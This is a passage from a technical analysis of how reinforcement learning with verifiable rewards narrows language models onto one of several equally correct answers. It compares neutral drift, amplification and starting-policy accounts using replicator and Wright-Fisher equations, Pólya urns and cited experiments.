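So the ratio of two correct outputs' probabilities depends on the scores that a training method gives them. For GRPO, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar define the score of a correct output as A⁺ averaged over the groups that contain it. That average depends on the correct mass and the group size but is the same for every correct output. φ₁ and φ₂ are therefore equal, and without an entropy bonus the ratio doesn't change. For example, if y₁, y₂ and y₃ have probabilities 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 and the correct mass doubles, their probabilities become 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08.

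The same equation gives different results for other methods. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. Its score difference is (π₁ − π₂)/p, so the more probable correct output increases its lead. Direct Preference Optimization learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It gives the rarer of two correct outputs the higher score, so their probabilities even out. Lochab and colleagues would reject the equal scores for GRPO, because its updates add to logits, not probabilities. But if the scores are equal, only noise can separate the correct outputs.

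### The Wright-Fisher equation

Noise enters through a second equation, named after a model of inheritance by the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher:

dπ_i = F_i dt + (1/√B)(√π_i dW_i − π_i Σ_k √π_k dW_k).

Here F_i is the right-hand side of the replicator equation and B is the batch size. Each dW is an independent random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The term √π_i dW_i is output i's own shock. The sum that follows subtracts from each output a share of the total shock proportional to its probability, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

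Together the shocks give π_i a variance of π_i(1 − π_i)/B per unit of time, which is the variance of the fraction of B samples that land on output i. This variance is largest when π_i is one half and zero when π_i is 0 or 1, so a probability that reaches 0 or 1 stays there.

The paper's main text omits the learning rate η from this equation. In the appendix, one update moves the policy by η(F + N/B − π), where N/B is the vector of sampled frequencies. One unit of time contains 1/η updates, so the noise variance is proportional to η/B, and the noise coefficient should be √(η/B).

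The theorem that derives the equation is also flawed. It lets η go to zero while η/B approaches a positive number, which is impossible because B is at least 1. Over a fixed stretch of time, shrinking η removes the noise and leaves only the replicator equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved a limit of this kind for the learning model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s.

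The Wright-Fisher equation can still describe the shares of the correct outputs, but only over about B/η² updates, which is 800 for η = 0.1 and B = 8. Any average push toward one output can build up over that many updates. A gap that grew by 1% per update would become nearly 3,000 times as large, if it stayed small enough to keep growing at that rate. Drift can therefore decide the winner only if the average update preserves the ratios between those shares almost exactly.

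### A rule that can be solved exactly

The linear reward-inaction rule, from the theory of learning, shows neutral drift without approximation. When a choice earns a reward, the learner moves that choice's probability a fraction a of the way to 1 and multiplies all the others by 1 − a. The probabilities stay the same when a choice earns no reward. If the size of the move is proportional to the reward r_i, the average change in π_i is aπ_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, which is the replicator term again.

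Now suppose that every output earns the same reward and the learner averages over K samples. An output with share q and count N moves to

q + a(N/K − q).

This is also the appendix update of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar with F = 0, a = η and K = B.

The average count is Kq, so the average new share is q. Sampling gives N/K a variance of q(1 − q)/K, so the new share has variance a²q(1 − q)/K. Subtracting the average of its square from its average gives

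average of the new q(1 − q) = (1 − a²/K) · q(1 − q).

Repeating the update shrinks the expected value of q(1 − q) towards zero. Since q(1 − q) is zero only when q is 0 or 1, the share can't settle anywhere in between. For a = 0.1, the expected value halves about every 550 updates when K = 8, and about every 4,400 when K = 64.

Averaged over many runs, an output's share q stays at its starting value. Every run eventually ends with q near 0 or near 1, so the average is then the fraction of runs that the output won. **An output therefore wins with probability equal to its starting share.** One that starts with 60% of the correct mass wins 60% of the time, whereas it would win every time if training followed the average update of the amplification account.

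With more than two outputs, the same factor applies to 1 − S, where S is the sum of the squared shares and 1 − S is the chance that two independently drawn correct answers differ. The table gives the expected value of 1 − S for three outputs that start with equal shares, with a = 0.1.

| Updates | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
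| 5,000 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

These are averages over runs. A single run does not decline smoothly, and its leader can change several times before one output takes over.

Under neutral drift, the average log-ratio between two outputs can change even though their average shares stay constant, because the log-ratio is a curved function of the share. The log-ratio equation in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's appendix includes a correction for this, which increases the lead of whichever output is ahead. For two outputs with shares 0.6 and 0.4, a = 0.1 and K = 8, the correction widens the log-ratio by about 0.0005 per update, whereas amplification at p = 0.5 would widen it by about 0.01. A small average widening of the log-ratio is therefore compatible with neutral drift, and an experiment that tracks shares avoids this ambiguity.

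### Genetic drift in search algorithms

Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms have analysed the same process for years. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm searches for a good string of bits by keeping a probability for each bit. It samples strings, selects the best, and moves the probabilities towards the bit values in those strings. A neutral bit has no effect on a string's quality, so selection favours neither of its values, but its probability still moves with every batch.

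Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, worked out how long this takes. For one algorithm in the family, population-based incremental learning, the update of a neutral bit is

new probability = (1 − ρ) × old probability + ρ × frequency among the μ selected strings.

This is the reward-inaction rule with ρ in place of a and μ in place of K. A bit whose probability starts at one half locks in after a number of updates proportional to μ/ρ², and the algorithm then samples the same value forever. The proof gives matching upper and lower bounds, so larger samples delay the lock-in but don't prevent it. If ρ is 1, the algorithm discards the old probability, and the update becomes the original Wright-Fisher model, in which each member of a new generation copies a random member of the previous one.

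Lock-in happens before the probability reaches 0 or 1. In the notation above, each update that doesn't sample an output multiplies its share q by 1 − a. If the output never appeared again, its expected number of samples, summed over all those updates, would be Kq/a. At q = a/K, which is 0.0125 for a = 0.1 and K = 8, this sum is 1, and the output has about a 37% chance of never appearing again. Doerr and Zheng's lock-in threshold, ρ/μ, is of this order.

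*General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) points out that a neutral bit's average probability stays at exactly one half, by symmetry, while random fluctuations carry the probability in any one run towards 0 or 1. An average over seeds would therefore not show this drift. The paper also analyses temporarily neutral bits. In LeadingOnes, a standard test problem, a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero, so a late bit has no effect until all the earlier bits are ones. Drift can push such a bit towards the wrong value before it begins to matter. The same can happen with two correct outputs that earn equal rewards in training and differ only later.

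Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar looked for drift in a toy environment with 12 outputs, eight of which were correct and belonged to three strategies. They ran five seeds for 5,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.15. They counted a run as fixed once one output had at least 75% of the probability and one strategy had at least 90%. Under GRPO, the median run became fixed after about 4,700 updates with batches of 16, but no run became fixed with batches of 64. STaR collapsed almost immediately.

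Batch size has an effect in the direction that drift predicts, but the published description can't produce these results. Its GRPO update multiplies every correct output by the same factor and uses no sampled counts, so only a tiny entropy term could change the ratios between correct outputs. Some source of noise must be missing from the description. The runs were also too slow for the simple form of drift. With a = 0.15 and K = 16, K/a² is about 710 updates, and one output should take over within about twice that on average. The runs took more than three times this upper figure. They are weak evidence for the theory's numbers, though they may still illustrate its general idea.

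### Why the classical urn stops at a mixture

Zero average change does not guarantee a winner. Doerr and Zheng quote a description of genetic drift as a general problem of martingales, which are processes whose expected next value equals their current value. According to that description, a martingale eventually stops at one end of its range, but the Pólya urn, which Lochab and colleagues compare to GRPO, is a counterexample.

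In Eggenberger and Pólya's original 1923 version, the urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each draw adds one ball of the colour drawn. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the final red share as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A final share between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore as likely as one outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, and the chance that either colour makes up the whole urn in the limit is zero. If the urn starts with more balls, the final share tends to be closer to the starting mixture. With ten of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is 0.11.

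Lochab and colleagues, whose version has K draws per step, say that one colour dominates with positive probability. That is true if "dominates" means holding a large majority, but their explanation requires one output to keep gaining until the others have almost disappeared.

The reward-inaction calculation also shows why neither colour takes over the urn. The urn's red share q moves a fraction a of the way towards the latest draw, but here a is 1 divided by the new number of balls, so it shrinks from 1/3 at the first draw to 1/4 at the second, 1/5 at the third, and so on. Each draw multiplies the expected value of q(1 − q) by 1 − a², and the product of these factors over all draws is 2/3. The expected value therefore falls from 1/4 towards 1/6 and never gets lower. With a fixed a, the product would go to zero.

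For one colour to take over the urn, the draws must not lose their influence too quickly. According to Pemantle's survey, when the number of balls added varies, the share ends at 0 or 1 exactly when the squares of the additions, each measured relative to the size of the urn, have an infinite sum. Adding one ninth of the urn's current contents at every draw would keep a at 0.1 and satisfy this condition. *Time-dependent Pólya urn* (2018) studies urns of this type and shows that the share still converges by the same martingale argument as in the classical urn, with the additions changing only where it can end.

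The other possibility is to change the odds of a draw, for example by making the chance of drawing a colour proportional to the square of its number of balls. With 60 red and 40 black, the next ball is then red with probability 0.69 instead of 0.60, so the red share rises on average. *Positive reinforced generalized time-dependent Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (2022) studies when this kind of reinforcement leads one colour to dominate. *Vertex reinforced branching random walks and generalized time-dependent Polya urns* (2026) allows several draws per step, as Lochab and colleagues do, and calls the criteria for one colour to take over a major question for such processes. An urn with these odds models amplification, whereas an urn whose additions keep pace with its contents models neutral drift and can end on a single colour without any average advantage for the leader.

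Under the neutral account, the learning-rate schedule strongly affects how much diversity survives. If a stays at 0.1 and K = 8, the chance that two correct answers differ falls on average to 29% of its starting value over 1,000 updates. If a instead falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over those updates, 66% remains. If a decayed as fast as 1/t, training would behave like the classical urn, and the shares would settle at a random mixture.

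### How far GRPO's own noise can carry the shares

Under both the reward-inaction rule and the Wright-Fisher equation, whose noise term contains no rewards, the output probabilities keep changing even after every output is correct. GRPO's noise, by contrast, fades as the wrong outputs disappear.

Suppose that in the running example y₁, y₂ and y₃ start tied at p = 0.15, with η = 0.1 and K = 8, and that GRPO's average effect on the gaps is exactly zero while its noise is unchanged. Adding up the variance of the pushes derived earlier then gives the typical size of the gap between y₁ and y₂.

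| Correct mass p | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.36 |

After about 10,000 updates, p reaches 0.999, and one output is typically only about 1.4 times as likely as another. Each further tenfold drop in the probability of a wrong answer adds only about 0.02 to the variance. With the same step size and group size, the reward-inaction rule would almost certainly have picked a single winner long before this point. In this example, neutral drift under GRPO's own noise therefore leaves a lasting mixture, much as the classical urn does.

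A larger learning rate or a smaller group would increase the spread, since the total variance is roughly proportional to η/K. Using the raw reward as the advantage would also make the noise persist. In a language model, unlike in the toy policy, prompts share parameters, so updates on harder prompts can add noise by shifting the shares on an easy prompt even after its own groups have stopped contributing.

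## The view that the starting policy chooses the winner

The calculations so far began at or near a tie, where chance has the most influence. A pretrained model rarely starts there. Its training text contains some methods far more often than others, so it begins reinforcement learning with more probability on some correct answers than on others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises a prominent view that pretraining has already put some probability on successful reasoning, and that reinforcement learning turns rare successes into reliable behaviour. For equally rewarded outputs, this suggests that the winner is usually the one that was most probable at the start.

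If a lead grows by itself, the starting order should also be the final order. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the noise-free equation that Geodesic derived to outputs with unequal rewards:

rate of change of g = π₁a₁ − π₂a₂,

where a is an output's reward minus the policy's average reward. If the rewards are equal, so are a₁ and a₂, and the more probable output pulls away. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the starting values of πa determine which output wins. This is right for equal rewards but not for unequal ones. Suppose a rare output earns 1, a common one earns 0.9 and the rest earn nothing. The common output gains at first, but once the average reward passes 0.9 its advantage turns negative, and the rare output eventually overtakes it. A head start is therefore decisive only between outputs with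 equal rewards.

### Toy runs with a head start

Lochab and colleagues tested head starts in the same 20-output environment as their even-start runs, with five seeds for each starting ratio. The last column gives the final entropy of the shares, which measures how even they are and is 100% when all three are equal.

| Starting ratio | Starting shares | Winner | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | y₁ three times, y₂ once, y₃ once | not given |
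| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | y₁ five times | 32% |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | y₁ five times | 16% |

An entropy of 32% corresponds to shares such as 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so even the mild head start led to a clear winner within 300 steps.

These runs are strong evidence against neutral drift in this environment. Under neutral drift, an output wins with probability equal to its starting share, so y₁ would win all five runs about 6% of the time from the larger head start and 1% of the time from the smaller one. It would win all ten runs in about one experiment in 1,500. The runs are weaker evidence that the favourite always wins, because a favourite that won only 74% of the time would still win all ten in about one experiment in twenty.

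### Selection and reinforcement

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the loss of diversity to two biases towards outputs that the base model already prefers. In their simplified model of training, the base model draws N outputs once. Every correct output that appears in the sample gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0, including correct outputs that the sample missed. Like Fan and colleagues, they solve for the best policy under a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution multiplies the base probability of each rewarded output by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

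The first bias, selection, concerns which outputs get the reward. An output with base probability π appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − π)^N. If two correct outputs have probabilities 0.06 and 0.03 and N is 8, they appear with probabilities 0.39 and 0.22. The likelier output is more likely to be reinforced, but the outcome is still partly luck, since the sample contains only the likelier one 31% of the time and only the rarer one 14% of the time.

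The average change in the gap is 1/β times the difference between the two outputs' probabilities of appearing. When both outputs are unlikely to appear, this is roughly N(π₁ − π₂)/β. Lochab and colleagues' formula for the growth of a lead has the same form, with ηA⁺ in place of 1/β, so selection amplifies a lead in a single large step. In the example, the difference between the two probabilities rises from 0.17 at N = 8 to a peak of about 0.26 near N = 23. It then shrinks towards zero, because both outputs almost always appear in a very large sample.

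The second bias, reinforcement, is that a correct output gains probability in proportion to its base probability. The proof assumes that every correct output gets the reward. Gai and colleagues call the larger gains disproportionate, but proportional gains leave the ratios between correct outputs' probabilities unchanged, as in Fan and colleagues' infinite-sample version. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same solution and notes that it preserves the base policy apart from the reweighting by reward. Selection is therefore the only one of the two biases that can widen the relative gap between correct outputs.

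A policy that preserves the base model's ratios between correct outputs can still put nearly all its probability on one of them. If the base model gives the only two correct outputs probabilities of 0.10 and 0.001, a policy that keeps this ratio and drops all wrong outputs puts 99% on the first. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that with a weak KL penalty and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution tends to be concentrated. Inherited ratios would explain this without any amplification or sampling noise. Lochab and colleagues trained without the penalty, so this target distribution does not describe their runs.

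### How much trained models inherit

If the starting policy limits what training can find, trained models should rarely solve problems that their base models could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this on seven models trained with RLVR. They drew thousands of answers per problem (4,096 or 8,192 in mathematics) from each trained model and its base model. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had unusually long training, they counted 2,388 correct solutions that both models found, 175 that only the base model found and 48 that only the trained model found. All seven trained models lost more correct solutions than they gained, although each kept at least 93% of those its base model found.

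These figures count problems solved, not different solutions to the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe them as counts of correct completions, but for every text-only model the mathematics counts, including problems that neither model solved, add up to 1,547, the number of problems in the six mathematics benchmarks. A model that began with five ways to solve a problem and ended with one would therefore count as having preserved the solution. The results show that the base model could already solve nearly all the problems solved after RLVR, but they don't show which of several possible solutions to a problem wins.

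He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, address that question more directly. They used GRPO to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and sampled 32 proofs per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model. Training had usually made the highest-ranked correct proofs more likely, but had almost never done so for the lowest-ranked correct ones. The starting-policy view predicts this, but they ranked whole texts, and a rare text may be an unusual wording of a common strategy.

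*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's outputs became more and more probable under its base model as RLVR training went on. Neutral drift alone would not cause this, because its winner would on average be no more probable under the base model than an ordinary correct sample. But training also removes wrong outputs, which may have been less probable to begin with, so the trend does not rule out neutral drift.

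### When the favourite loses

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to the simplest form of the view. They pretrained small language models from scratch on mixtures of datasets with recognisable solution formats, then trained them on school mathematics problems. One 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in TinyGSM's. It switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the training problems.

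TinyGSM solutions were more often correct, so the two formats were not equally rewarded. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, even though the starting proportions stayed similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. They call this a failure of training. So in a network with shared parameters, neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy reliably predicts the winner.

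A reasoning style can also become much more common overall because training matches styles to problems, without beating an equally good alternative on any one problem. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned more than one style of reasoning trained on mixtures of two problem types. After training, the fraction of forward-style reasoning closely matched the fraction of problems that suited it, whether the mixture was 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. Nguyen and colleagues report that Qwen models shifted from code to natural-language reasoning, but this is also hard to interpret as a win over an equally good alternative, because natural language was more accurate on the training problems.

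### The underdog's chance

Suppose two outputs really are equally good and one starts ahead by a gap g₀. The growth rate and noise derived earlier give the chance that the other one, the underdog, overtakes it for good. Near a tie, one update changes the gap to

new g = (1 + λ)g + noise,

with λ = η√(p(1 − p))/m. The noise has mean zero and, unless correct samples are very rare, a variance σ² close to 2η²(1 − p)/(mK).

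The head start grows at every update, while a random push that arrives at update t has missed t updates of growth. Measured against the head start, that push counts only 1/(1 + λ)^t as much. Dividing the gap after many updates by the total growth therefore gives

g₀ + (noise at update 1)/(1 + λ) + (noise at update 2)/(1 + λ)² + …

The underdog wins if this sum is negative. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to a geometric series, which comes to about σ²/(2λ) when λ is small. Substituting the two formulas cancels m and one factor of η, leaving

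s² = (η/K) · √((1 − p)/p).

A sum of many small independent pushes is approximately normal, so

chance that the underdog wins = Φ(−g₀/s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

For η = 0.1, K = 8 and p = 0.5, s is 0.112. A head start of 1.1 to 1 is a gap of 0.095, so the underdog's chance of winning is Φ(−0.85), or about 20%. The table compares this with larger groups and with neutral drift, in which the underdog's chance is its starting share of the pair.

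| Head start | Underdog wins, K = 8 | Underdog wins, K = 64 | Under neutral drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1 | 46% | 40% | 50% |
| 1.05 to 1 | 33% | 11% | 49% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 20% | 1% | 48% |
| 1.25 to 1 | 2% | under 0.001% | 44% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.01% | under 0.001% | 40% |

Chance can overcome a small head start but almost never a moderate one. The mild skew in the toy runs favored y₁ over y₂ by 1.25 to 1. With the settings in the table, y₁ would win all five such runs about 89% of the time. Lochab and colleagues don't give the group size or learning rate for their toy runs, so the formula can't be checked directly against those runs.

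Chance has most of its effect early in training. With two correct outputs and p = 0.5, λ is 0.025, and about 86% of the variance s² comes from the first 40 updates. If the output that started out less likely has not caught up by then, it is unlikely to win.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats p as fixed, although p rises during training. If p instead rises along its average path, the earlier comparison between the growth of the gap and the growth of the odds of a correct answer gives the same formula, with p at its starting value and s² multiplied by 4a/(4a + 1), where a = M/(M + m) and M is the number of equally likely wrong outputs. With 3 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones, the factor is 0.77, which lowers the underdog's chance in the main example from 20% to about 17%, so fixing p is a fairly harmless simplification. The starting value of p has a larger effect. At p = 0.15,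 as in the running example, the chance is about 28%.

The formula also assumes a small gap, because the growth rate is proportional to the gap only near a tie. It compares two outputs at a time, and the favourite is more likely to lose when it has more rivals. If two rivals each start behind by 1.1 to 1, the favourite loses about 31% of the time, compared with 20% for one such rival. "Winning" here means staying ahead, and the leader may not have taken nearly all the correct mass by the time p approaches 1, as the earlier calculations showed.

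The most restrictive assumption is that the policy is tabular, meaning each output has its own independent logit. In a language model, outputs share parameters, which can add noise or make the same strategy more likely on many prompts at once. Also, η in the formula is the step size for a logit, which can't be read directly from a network's learning rate. The percentages in the table therefore don't carry over to language models, but the comparison between g₀ and s is still the relevant one.

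### How near to a tie real outputs are

Whether the starting policy determines the winner depends on what counts as an output. Two whole texts almost never have similar probabilities. If two 500-token solutions differ in log-probability by an average of 0.01 per token, the total gap is 5, and one is about 150 times as likely as the other. But a long text rarely appears twice in a group, so it makes more sense to compare strategies, each of which covers many texts. Two strategies can have similar total probabilities even when no two of their texts do.

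Direct measurements of those totals are scarce. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counts distinct approaches in sets of 16 answers to mathematics problems. The base model, Qwen2.5-3B, averages 2.30 approaches, and after GRPO the average is 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training seeds. So the base model often has an alternative to lose, but the count doesn't show how evenly matched the approaches are. An average of 2.3 could come from a mixture of problems with two or three equally likely approaches, or from problems where the approaches split 85%, 12% and 3%. In the second case the leading approach starts about seven times as likely as the next, and noise of the size in the table would essentially never overturn that lead. The spread across seeds doesn't show whether the same approach wins each time, because two runs can keep the same number of approaches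 without keeping the same ones.

How often the strategy that starts behind wins depends on how much the starting gap varies between prompts. In a simple model, the gap between two strategies follows a normal distribution across prompts, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The strategy that starts behind then wins on a fraction arctan(s/τ)/180° of prompts. With s = 0.112, this is 3.5% if τ is 1, where head starts of 2 or 3 to 1 are common, and 16% if τ is 0.2, where most head starts are below 1.25 to 1.

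All three explanations fit the equation for the new gap. In neutral drift, λ is zero, so only noise moves the gap. The amplification account and the starting-policy view both need a positive λ for the leader to pull away, but they differ over the size of g₀ relative to s. The seed often determines the winner if real strategies start within about s of a tie, whereas the base model has already determined it if they start several times s apart.

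## Whether the average update favours the leader

The growth rate λ is positive in the amplification account and zero under neutral drift. Lochab and colleagues derive a positive rate for GRPO, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive a rate of zero for the same algorithm. Both derivations give every correct sample the same advantage, but they differ in how they turn the gradient of the objective into a change in the policy.

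### Same right-hand side, different left-hand side

With plain rewards, the replicator equation changes each output's probability by

change in π_i = η · π_i(r_i − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Gradient ascent on the logits of a softmax policy gives

change in z_i = η · π_i(r_i − r̄).

The two rules have the same right-hand side, but one adds it to a probability and the other to a logit. Suppose y₁ has probability 0.3, y₂ has 0.2 and the wrong outputs share the remaining 0.5. With η = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.015 for y₁ and 0.010 for y₂. Adding these amounts to the probabilities raises both by 5%, so their ratio stays at 1.5. The logit rule widens the gap between the two logits by 0.005, or in general by η(1 − p)(π₁ − π₂), as in Geodesic's proof.

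The matrix that explains the discrepancy appears in an appendix of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar. Let S be the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, minus the outer product of the probability vector with itself. The replicator equation multiplies the rewards by S once. S is also the derivative of the softmax, so training on logits uses it twice, first to turn the rewards into a logit gradient and then to turn the logit changes into probability changes. In their main text, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar say that training uses stochastic gradient descent on logits, and they defend the softmax by noting that any policy without zero probabilities can be matched by some set of logits. This shows that a softmax can represent the policy at the end of the replicator path, but not that gradient descent follows that path.

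The replicator equation describes the natural gradient. The plain gradient gives the logit change of a given length that most increases expected reward. Changing a rare output's logit barely affects its probability, so most of the step goes to common outputs. The natural gradient removes this bias by measuring length by how far the distribution moves.

So for a softmax with a separate logit for each output and one gradient step per batch, Lochab and colleagues are right about GRPO's average update. With several steps per batch, GRPO stops reinforcing a correct output once its probability has risen by a set percentage, often 20%. An output drawn three times and one drawn once can then rise by the same percentage, which moves GRPO towards the neutral result. But an output missing from the batch still falls behind, and the less probable output is missing more often.

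### Other training rules

The table compares the average change in the gap under several rules. The example uses the probabilities above, except in the row where every output is correct, which uses 0.6 and 0.4. Step sizes are not comparable across rules, so the sign of each change matters more than its size.

| Training rule | Average change in g | Example, η = 0.1 | Effect on a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
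| Policy gradient on softmax logits | ηp(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂) | +0.005 | widens while wrong outputs remain |
| GRPO on softmax logits, large groups | η√(p(1 − p))(q₁ − q₂) | +0.010 | widens while wrong outputs remain |
| Natural gradient or replicator equation | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| Softmax logits, no baseline, every output correct | 0 | 0 | unchanged, but noisy |
| STaR, replicator model | η(q₁ − q₂) | +0.020 | widens even when every output is correct |
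| STaR, one gradient step on softmax logits | η(1 − p)(q₁ − q₂) | +0.010 | widens while wrong outputs remain |
| DPO, replicator model | opposite in sign to g | negative | narrows |

Without a baseline, an update on a single sample moves the policy even when every output is correct. If the shares of y₁ and y₂ are 0.6 and 0.4, drawing y₁ widens the gap by 0.8η and drawing y₂ narrows it by 1.2η. Since y₁ is drawn 60% of the time and y₂ 40%, these changes cancel on average. Individual updates still move the gap at random, by about 0.035 each at a tie between two outputs with η = 0.1 and K = 8.

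How much an output's frequency affects its update depends on how the update is modelled. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compare GRPO with STaR, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. They score a correct output by its share of the correct samples under STaR, but by the advantage of a single copy under GRPO. The replicator equation then multiplies either score by the output's probability, so frequency counts twice for STaR and once for GRPO. This is why their theory predicts a winner-takes-all collapse for STaR and neutral drift for GRPO. If the update is instead modelled on softmax logits, frequency counts twice for both methods.

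If imitation continues until the model exactly reproduces its filtered samples, each output's new share is its fraction of the correct samples, which on average equals its old share. The average update therefore does not favour the leader, and the process is the original Wright-Fisher model.

The result for DPO also depends on a simplification. DPO compares each output's probability with its probability under a reference model, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar replace the reference probabilities with a single constant, which is why the rarer of two correct outputs catches up. With a real reference model, the same logic would even out how much the outputs have gained relative to the reference, so an initial imbalance could survive. The paper's DPO simulation also allows comparisons to end in ties. Training on ties between correct outputs directly pushes their probabilities together, which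 ordinary DPO on preferred and rejected pairs does not do.

### Neutral on average, but able to commit

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the natural and plain gradients on a softmax policy that chooses among actions with fixed, positive rewards. With exact gradients, both reach the best action, and the natural gradient gets there exponentially faster. When the gradients are estimated from the policy's own samples, the plain gradient still converges to the best action, but sampling noise can make the natural gradient settle permanently on any action, including a bad one.

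The sampled natural gradient divides the reward of the drawn output by that output's probability, which keeps the update correct on average. The output's logit rises by ηr/π, where η is the learning rate, r is the reward and π is the probability. Two equally rewarded outputs gain the same amount on average, because the rarer one is drawn less often but gains more each time. The gain from one draw has no upper limit as π shrinks. With η = 0.1 and a reward of 1, a single draw of an output with probability 0.001 raises its logit by 100.

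Mei and colleagues measure this aggressiveness with the committal rate. Imagine that the sampler draws the same action a at every step. The committal rate is the largest power α for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α after t steps. (Formally it is a supremum, so it can be infinite.)

The plain softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. Each push on action a's logit contains a factor 1 − π(a), so the pushes weaken as a takes over, and 1 − π(a) shrinks only like 1/t. The chance of drawing a forever is the product of its probabilities at all steps. Here that product is zero, so some other action will eventually appear. With the sampled natural gradient, every draw of a adds at least ηr to its logit, so 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. The product is then positive, so a run can draw one action forever. Mei and colleagues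 prove that an algorithm with a committal rate above 1 for any inferior action can't be certain to reach the best one.

Their theorems assume a unique best action, but the argument about sampling one action forever needs only a positive reward, so it also covers ties. Suppose two correct outputs start out equally likely and there is no baseline. With η = 1, about 82% of training runs only ever sample the first output drawn. With η = 0.1, under 1% do, though a run can still settle on one output later. The exact natural gradient would keep the two outputs equally likely.

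Baselines change this behaviour without changing the average update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that, contrary to standard optimisation theory, the curvature of the objective and the noise in the gradient do not determine how such policies learn. According to Mei and colleagues, Chung's group found a baseline between the best and second-best rewards that makes the sampled natural gradient converge even though its variance grows without limit. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends the result to the ordinary baseline, the policy's expected reward. It concludes that this baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, since their variance is unbounded with or without it.

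When two outputs are both correct, subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the push on a drawn output relative to the other from η/π to η(1 − b)/π. The average change in the gap between them is zero for every b. But if b is the expected reward p, the pushes shrink as wrong outputs disappear, as they do in GRPO, so the policy may stop changing before it concentrates on one output.

### Tokens, shared weights and Adam

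A language model applies its softmax to tokens, not to whole answers, and this weakens the case for direct amplification. Suppose two strategies begin with different tokens. If each prefix has its own logits, the average update to the gap between those two tokens is

change in g = η[π₁(Q₁ − V) − π₂(Q₂ − V)],

where Q is the chance of success after choosing a token and V is the average of Q over all tokens at that position. If both strategies succeed half the time and no other token has any probability, then Q₁, Q₂ and V are all 0.5. The average change is zero, although half of all answers are wrong. Wrong answers produced later in the text do not amplify the choice of strategy. For that, there must be a worse option at the same position.

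Sampling noise still moves the choice, because a group can happen to contain more successes from one strategy. Neutral drift describes this choice better, at least at first. A slower kind of amplification can follow. The strategy that the model uses more often gets more practice, so its later steps may improve faster. The update then favours it because it has a higher chance of success. The toy policy with one logit per complete answer can't show this difference.

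Shared weights add further effects. If a gradient step changes the weights, the logit of output i moves by

η Σ_j G_ij π_j(r_j − r̄),

where G_ij measures how strongly the logits of i and j depend on the same weights. In the toy policy, G_ij is 1 when i and j are the same output and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that two correct outputs have an overlap of c with each other and none with the wrong outputs. The average change in their gap becomes

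η(1 − c)(1 − p)(π₁ − π₂).

With an overlap of 0.9, the gap grows at a tenth of the rate in the toy model, so closely related solutions can rise together for a long time, much as the replicator equation predicts.

Shared weights can also break a tie without any noise. If y₁'s logit responds more strongly to the weights than y₂'s, y₁ gains more from the same reward even when the two are equally likely. Training on other prompts can also favour y₁ if it strengthens features that only y₁ uses. In these cases the average update favours y₁, so y₁ would tend to win across random seeds.

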